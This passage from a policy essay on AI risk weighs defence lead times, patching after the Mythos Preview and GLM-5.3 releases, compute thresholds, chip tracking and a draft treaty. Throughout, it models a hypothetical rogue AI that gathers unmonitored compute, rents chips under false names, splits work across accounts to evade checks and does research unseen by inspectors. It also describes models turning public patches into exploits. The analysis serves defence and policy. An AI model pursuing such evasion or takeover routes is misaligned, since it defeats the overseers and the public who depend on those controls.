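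### Replies from the defenders' side

Heim and Pilz are more hopeful about relative dangers. They expect leading developers to use their better models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But they warn that biotechnology may favour attack so heavily that even better models do not help defenders much.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that biological defence is not hopeless. He is responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which an AI kills nearly all humans with biological weapons in 2030. His main objection is that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. If the strongest AI could cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest could surely install filters,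 lamps and sensors in buildings.

He estimates that cleaner air might cut the number of people each infected person infects by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these give a factor of 18, near the top of his overall estimate of 10 to 20. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. A factor of 18 would bring that to one or fewer, so an outbreak would die out, but a factor of 10 would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, and the outbreak would keep growing.

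These figures depend on nearly everyone having the protection. If the cleaner air reaches only the places where half of all infections happen, transmission falls to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5% of its former level, a 1.6-fold reduction instead of a fourfold one. The combined factor drops from 18 to 7.2, and a disease that would otherwise spread from one person to 15 still spreads to about two.

Buterin expects defence to win in the end in cyber security. Once everyone has good bug-finding tools, developers can run them on their own code before release, leaving little for attackers to find. He acknowledges that this is more optimistic than the mainstream expert view. Some bugs will remain because it is hard to specify what people want a program to do, and because developers will prefer to write more code for uses where security matters less. On persuasion, he imagines each person having an AI that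 checks the claims of a stronger, manipulative one.

Buterin's defences don't have to work perfectly. A high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose. It is less likely to deter a small rogue AI that expects its operators or the police to shut it down anyway.

He also says that defence succeeds only if the attacker does not control every local security force, cannot hack all defences at once, and does not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody bothers to resist. A rogue AI with 0.03% of the world's compute would find all three difficult, so his argument is in one way stronger here than in the scenario he was answering, where the hostile AI leads the field. The argument is weak on the speed of physical work, because his confidence depends on AI transforming industry within a few years. If software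 improves much faster than construction does, an attacker could get the necessary ability long before most buildings have filters.

Buterin and those who trust a large lawful share of compute also disagree about who should hold that share. He thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so he sees some value in the spread of AI. Dividing the lawful majority among many companies and countries, rather than leaving it with a single developer, would address his concern.

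### The lead as time to prepare

Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between when leading developers first encounter a dangerous capability and when it spreads to others. Developers can use this time to warn governments and build defences. AISI similarly describes open models' lag behind closed ones in hacking as time for defenders with access to closed models to prepare.

The clearest example began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted access to it. Anthropic regarded it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to organisations that maintain important software. Z.ai announced its open-weight GLM-5.3 in mid-August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good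 at finding flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls.

Anthropic judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview had reached the public. Defenders therefore had a little under five months to prepare. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing a competitor's open model as dangerous, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

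### What defenders did with five months

Large software makers used the time well. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had already worked with Anthropic using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that this model found 22 flaws in two weeks. Fourteen were serious, equal to almost a fifth of all the serious Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. The pace rose again with Mythos Preview, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

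Other companies sped up their patching too. One release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 serious flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. By the time a flaw is published, somebody has usually fixed it or is fixing it, so the surge suggests that defenders are fixing more flaws. It also gives attackers more information about flaws in machines whose owners have not updated them.

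The record is weaker for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in this software. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 marked as fixed by 2 November. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 4,866 more had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed, and another 193 were waiting to be sent. These figures exclude duplicates and findings that Anthropic withdrew.

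Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its dashboard for the same date, with 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported. The two sources list nearly the same number of reports, but the dashboard lists three times as many fixes. The ledger is probably out of date. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. Since then, the dashboard figure has risen by 208 and the ledger's by 15. Garrity also traced 442 officially numbered flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed.

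Maintainers had therefore fixed between 4% and 12% of the reported flaws. Neither figure fairly measures the whole programme. More than half of the reports had been added to the ledger in the previous two months, so many maintainers had little time to respond. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

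Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which Garrity takes as a sign that the danger is exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders had found and fixed the flaws first, so it is weak evidence of exaggeration.

### The test on Firefox

GLM-5.3's $1,000 attacks on Firefox showed what an outsider could do once the five months were over. The attacks could read files on a visitor's computer when the visitor just opened a web page. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, ran that test to study the "patch gap", the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines.

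*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the attacks worked against every Firefox release that was current between 17 September and 26 October. Each release stayed current for about a week on average. A Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), says that the model needed 12 to 48 hours for each attack. The model had to find one unpublished flaw itself. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159, released on 27 October, after the researchers reported it.

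Mozilla had been one of the best-prepared defenders, with months of access to a stronger model and hundreds of extra fixes. Its work removed many old flaws, but anyone who could read the code could still learn something from each new fix. A lead of months doesn't help much here, because the attacker starts from the defender's own work and only has to act before the next update.

The same model failed against Google's Chrome browser, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on the attempt. A stronger model might succeed, but the contrast suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how the target program is built and updated.

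Closed models had shown similar abilities earlier. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows. These counts don't show which model is better, because Mythos Preview was scored on each patch, while GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes available for a release.

Attackers may not need to see a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents could find a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before a patch was public. Open-source projects often tell a few people about a flaw privately while they prepare the fix. A leaked hint, once of limited use to an attacker, can now be enough to find the flaw.

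### Six months against a patch and a vaccine

Suppose defenders get a new hacking model six months before outsiders do. They spend two months finding flaws and checking which ones are real. Owners then need three months to fix half of the affected machines, another three to fix half of the rest, and so on. Three months is realistic for slow-moving organisations. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the ratings company Moody's.

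If the lag is L months, the share of machines still open to attack when outsiders catch up is

0.5^((L − 2)/3)

The share still exposed to the old flaws is 63% with a four-month lag, 40% with a six-month lag and 10% with a twelve-month lag. If checking the flaws takes four months instead of two, a six-month lag also leaves 63% exposed, so saving two months of checking has the same effect as adding two months of lag. For a browser that updates itself and fixes half of its users' machines every week, a six-month lag leaves almost nobody exposed.

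Whether 40% is acceptable depends on the attack. It would still more than halve the money a criminal could extort from randomly chosen victims, but it would achieve very little against an attacker who needs to get into only one of a hundred power companies.

A medical countermeasure takes longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine in December, about 11 months later. Vaccinating half the world's population took roughly another year. At that pace, even if work on a vaccine began on the first day of a six-month lead, outsiders would have the capability about five months before regulators approved the vaccine and about 17 months before half the world had received it.

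The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would leave nearly three months of the six-month lead for vaccination, enough to reach about 11% of the world's population at the average pace of 2021.

But defenders would usually not know which pathogen to prepare for, so work on a specific vaccine could begin only after an attack. The lead is useful for measures that work against many pathogens, such as air filters, early detection, stocks of protective equipment and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Six months is enough to order masks but far too short to refit most public buildings, so preparations like that have to begin before any model reaches the dangerous level.

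### Putting lawful compute to work

Chips that serve paying customers, train the next model or stand idle do not contribute to defence. If lawful owners use only 0.1% of their chips for defence, their advantage over the hypothetical pool of 10,000 H100 equivalents falls from 3,800 to 1 to 3.8 to 1. If law and caution also make each defending chip a tenth as effective, the rogue AI has an advantage of about 2.6 to 1, provided it uses its whole pool to attack. The lawful side would then need to commit about 100,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.26% of its total, to match the rogue AI.

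That is small compared with what lawful owners have, but somebody has to commit it in advance. A cloud company that has rented out all its chips can't easily take them back during an attack, so it would need contracts that allow this or its own reserve. Defenders also need permission to run the strongest models on the systems they protect. A company that restricts its best model to a few partners leaves everyone else to defend themselves with weaker ones.

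Beyond that point, more compute may not help. Flaws pass through a series of stages, and the slowest stage limits how many get fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after this review. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly, without the same independent check. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026) that the bottleneck was its human capacity to check findings. It had about 29,000 candidates and 6,000 reviews then, so in under four weeks the number of candidates grew by about 9,000 and the number of reviews by fewer than 400.

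Doubling the compute for finding flaws would therefore mostly have added to the backlog. Compute would be more useful if AI could reliably do the checking and repair, but results so far are mixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had at least partly assessed by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed a verdict. When a company with abundant compute sends reports like these, a few people with little time have to check them.

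AI-written repairs need checking as well. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws under various conditions. Both models had low success rates, and their repairs often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw or changed how the program behaved. The researchers chose hard cases, and newer models may do better, but the results give maintainers good reason not to install such repairs automatically.

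This is a mild form of the problem that Byrnes described. The good AI works quickly, but people don't yet trust it to act alone, and their caution is often justified. A rogue AI doesn't need a maintainer's approval and loses little when an attack fails. For the lawful share of compute to count in relative contests, its owners have to pay for chips and also for the people and tests that turn findings into installed fixes. For fixed dangers, the equivalent is paying for laboratories, factories and building work, because chips can improve the plans but can't do the construction.

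## Comparing measures by the time they buy

Software repairs, vaccines and building work all take time, and governments can gain some of it by slowing outsiders down. The crossing formula, ln(R/P)/ln(g) for a pool of fixed size, lets us compare ways of doing this in months. Shrinking the pool by a factor k lengthens the wait by

delay = ln(k) / ln(g)

years. Neither the frontier model's requirement (R) nor the pool's original size (P) affects the result, so the delay is less uncertain than the date itself.

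| Cut in the outside pool | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 months | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Tenfold | 25 months | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| Hundredfold | 50 months | 24 months | 18 months | 14 months |

The column for a g of 20 uses MIRI's forecast. All the figures assume that the pool stays at its new size after a cut. If it instead grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's capacity has, a tenfold cut at a g of 10 gives a delay of eight months rather than twelve. If the pool is already three times as large as it needs to be, the first threefold cut adds no delay.

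### Why limits on chips lose force

Each further year of delay requires shrinking the pool by another factor of g. If g is 10, then to keep the crossing equally far away, the authorities would have to shrink a pool of 10,000 H100s to 1,000 within one year, 100 within two and 10 within three.

Small clusters are much harder to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Enforcement would go from fairly easy to quite difficult in about two years at a g of 10, and in about four years at a g of 3.

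The last stage is consumer hardware. A gaming computer has about a fortieth of the computing power of 16 H100s, so a limit that starts at 16 H100s would have to cover gaming computers after 1.6 years at a g of 10, or 3.4 years at a g of 3. The limit would probably fall more slowly than this, because some methods save less compute in small runs. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

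### Tracking chips and checking customers

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty, initially between the United States and China. Under the treaty, every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would move into facilities open to inspectors. Countries would have 120 days to register these clusters and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. To find older chips, governments would use sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers.

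Scher and colleagues argue that the older chips matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

The limit also covers memory, at 1,280 GB per cluster, so an operator would have to declare the three H100 servers needed to run Kimi K3. But the operator would probably not have to declare the recycled server that keeps most of the model in ordinary memory.

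Chips can also leave lawful control without being moved, for example when a rogue AI rents them under a false name. Cloud companies can make this harder by verifying customers' identities and watching for large training runs. A determined customer could evade these checks by splitting the work among many accounts and companies. That would hardly hinder someone running copies of a model, but scattering 10,000 chips this way would delay training by about eight months at a g of 10, so the checks are useful even when customers can evade them.

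A more serious objection is that governments could abuse the power that inspectors and chip registers give them. Scher and colleagues answer that the present race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. That answer will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Monitoring built into the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop. At a g of 10, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 100 to 100,000 in that time.

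### Slowing the research

Slowing algorithmic progress multiplies the wait, so it adds the most time when the crossing is still far off. If the yearly fall in the compute needed drops from 10-fold to 3-fold, the wait becomes 2.1 times as long. The table applies this to a pool of 10,000 H100s with fast links, starting from a g of 10.

| Measure | Extra months if R is 10^26 | Extra months if R is 5 × 10^26 |
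|---|---|---|
| Halve the pool | 4 | 4 |
| Cut the pool tenfold | 12 | 12 |
| Publish all new methods seven months late | 7 | 7 |
| Slow g from 10 to 3 | 7 | 17 |
| Cut the pool tenfold and slow g to 3 | 33 | 42 |

Cutting the pool of compute outside lawful control and slowing research together cause a longer delay than the sum of their separate delays, because a given cut adds more time when algorithms improve more slowly. A tenfold cut adds 25 months once algorithmic efficiency grows only threefold a year (g = 3).

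Delaying publication gains time only once, since outsiders then follow at the same speed as before. It doesn't slow the leading developers' own work, so their lead grows. Limiting the research itself slows everyone, including defenders who need better models to find software flaws.

The draft treaty restricts research and publication on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on decentralised training, and on more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions would normally be a bad idea but see no alternative, because progress in methods would otherwise undo the limits on chips. They worry about the steady fall in compute requirements, but also about a sudden advance like the transformer and entirely different kinds of AI that need far less compute.

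Ideas are much harder to police than chips, because a new training method can fit in an email. But Scher and colleagues argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and that most of them want to obey the law. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The paper's precedents include a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. However, people who learn a better training method may already own the chips they need to use it, without having to obtain anything like the uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon requires.

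The ban would also have to cover ordinary data work. There is evidence that better data accounts for much of the saving in compute, so much of the decline would continue if the ban left data out. The draft counts data curation and data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, but banning them could affect any company that cleans text for training.

The restrictions would also harm open science, because researchers could no longer freely share or check results in the restricted areas, and the line between a medical application and a general method is often unclear. But the restrictions can be narrow, and scientists sometimes accept them. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Delaying publication would harm science less than a ban, but it would also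 gain less time if the crossing is far away.

AI systems that do research weaken the plan further. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the field much by themselves. They warned that if models could, governments would have to control how people run them as well as how they train them. Cotra concludes that AI is already dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, which suggests that models have reached this point or are close to it. A rogue AI would ignore the ban, and interviews with human researchers would not detect its work.

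### Keeping weights and teachers out of reach

For an outsider with few chips, access to weights matters more than any of these measures. Someone with 24 H100s can run a model like Kimi K3 as soon as its weights are public, which usually happens within a year of the frontier reaching that level. Without the weights, that person would have to wait three to eight years before starting a training run on those chips, according to the formula with R from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 and g from 10 to 3. To stop a pool of 10,000 H100s from running Kimi K3, the authorities would have to shrink it more than 400-fold.

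This applies only to future models, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept this and would instead forbid using more than 10^23 FLOP to train existing models further.

EU law already requires developers of models classed as posing "systemic risk" to secure them against theft and misuse, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. This requirement does not stop developers from choosing to publish their models.

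Limiting distillation makes training more expensive but doesn't prevent it. If an outsider loses access to new teacher models, their g might fall from about 10 to about 3. This would add the same 7 to 17 months of delay as slowing research, but only for that outsider. Enforcement is hard because distillation needs so little text that a customer could collect it through many small accounts. Developers can limit access to their strongest models, but then lawful customers lose access too.

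Closing off weights would also hurt defenders. A hospital or a volunteer programmer can run an open-weight model on private code without sending the code to an outside company or waiting for admission to a restricted programme. Closing off weights would also concentrate power in the few companies that hold the best models, which is Buterin's main worry.

Developers could reduce these drawbacks by publishing weights later instead of never. In the earlier example of slow-moving organisations, six more months of lag cut the share of machines still exposed by three quarters. A delay helps only if software maintainers can use the closed models in the meantime, and Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was much too short. The case for holding weights back is stronger for models that could help someone make a pathogen, because defenders cannot protect people from a pathogen the way they patch software.

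### Making better use of the delay

Faster defence doesn't change the crossing date, but it makes each month before that date more valuable. In the same example, cutting two months from the time taken to check software flaws protected as many machines as two more months of lag. The authorities would have to remove about a third of the outside pool to gain two months through chip controls if g is 10, or about a sixth if g is 3. Paying more people to check and repair flaws is probably easier than finding 3,000 hidden H100s.

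Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are too hard to defend against, and that attackers may act before defences are ready. The objection is sound for fixed dangers, where defences take years to build. But faster patching doesn't depend on a treaty or on knowing where the hidden chips are, so governments can begin it while they argue about the other measures.

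### Thresholds in law

Several laws and proposals use training compute thresholds to single out models. These thresholds bind lawful developers, so they affect a rogue AI mainly through what those developers publish or fail to protect.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can contest this by showing that the model's abilities don't justify the label (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

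These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

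The 10^25 FLOP threshold dates from 2023 and is becoming a poorer guide to a model's capabilities. GPT-4 was the first model above it, but the presumption does not cover DeepSeek-V3, a better model trained with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. To still cover the capabilities that 10^25 FLOP could achieve three years ago, the threshold would now have to be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP if g had been 3, or 10^22 if g had been 10.

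The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect changes such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The political pressure is mostly to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026 but had not committed to a change by April. It appears not to have changed the threshold since.

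A compute threshold meant to identify the newest models, whose abilities nobody knows yet, can rise with the frontier. But to keep a known dangerous capability under supervision, the threshold has to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach that capability.

A threshold that falls over time soon covers many models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Epoch's median projection is that even a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 for 2030. The 2027 projection may be too high, because Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

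The same statement raises a problem for California's SB 53. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds notes that the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not meet that definition, although some of them advanced the frontier.

### Proposals for limits that can tighten

In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes compute limits that an international agency could lower to compensate for better algorithms, or raise if developers could guarantee safety. He would forbid training runs above 10^27 FLOP and limit a running AI system to 10^20 FLOP per second, the full speed of about 100,000 H100s. The United States would impose the training limit first and then negotiate an agreement with China and others. Connected clusters of more than about 1,000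 H100s would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing.

His way of counting also closes the distillation loophole, because a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train its teacher. Regulators would still have to find out which teacher a developer had used.

Even Grok 4 took only about half as much compute as the starting limit allows, so the plan, which is still a proposal, would probably constrain today's developers only after the agency tightened the limit. At a g of 10, the agency would have to lower it tenfold every year just to hold capability steady, each time outlawing training runs that had been legal the year before. Aguirre accepts that slower medical progress would be a real loss, but argues that narrower AI tools could provide most of the benefits.

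The draft treaty starts with much lower thresholds. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and could use only methods on an approved list. MIRI chose low figures because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and developers can test a model only after training it. With 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could go unmonitored, an outsider would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. In an emergency, the treaty's technical director could change the thresholds for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change.

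The draft treaty relies on the old estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. MIRI imagined that the treaty might take one to two years to come into force. After two years at the threefold rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. At the 20-fold rate that MIRI later forecast, it would match one of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Grok 4's compute, and the negotiators would have to lower the limit before the treaty began.

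Another commenter thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to build superintelligence. One H100 at full speed could perform that many operations in 28 hours, which would make any threshold impractical to enforce, so the commenter wanted a plan that didn't depend on one. MIRI's answer to this kind of worry is to restrict research before methods this efficient exist.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the United States and China start with smaller steps, first tracking their own chips and later notifying each other of major training runs. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU has backed an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 other countries. The United States opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hinder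 innovation.
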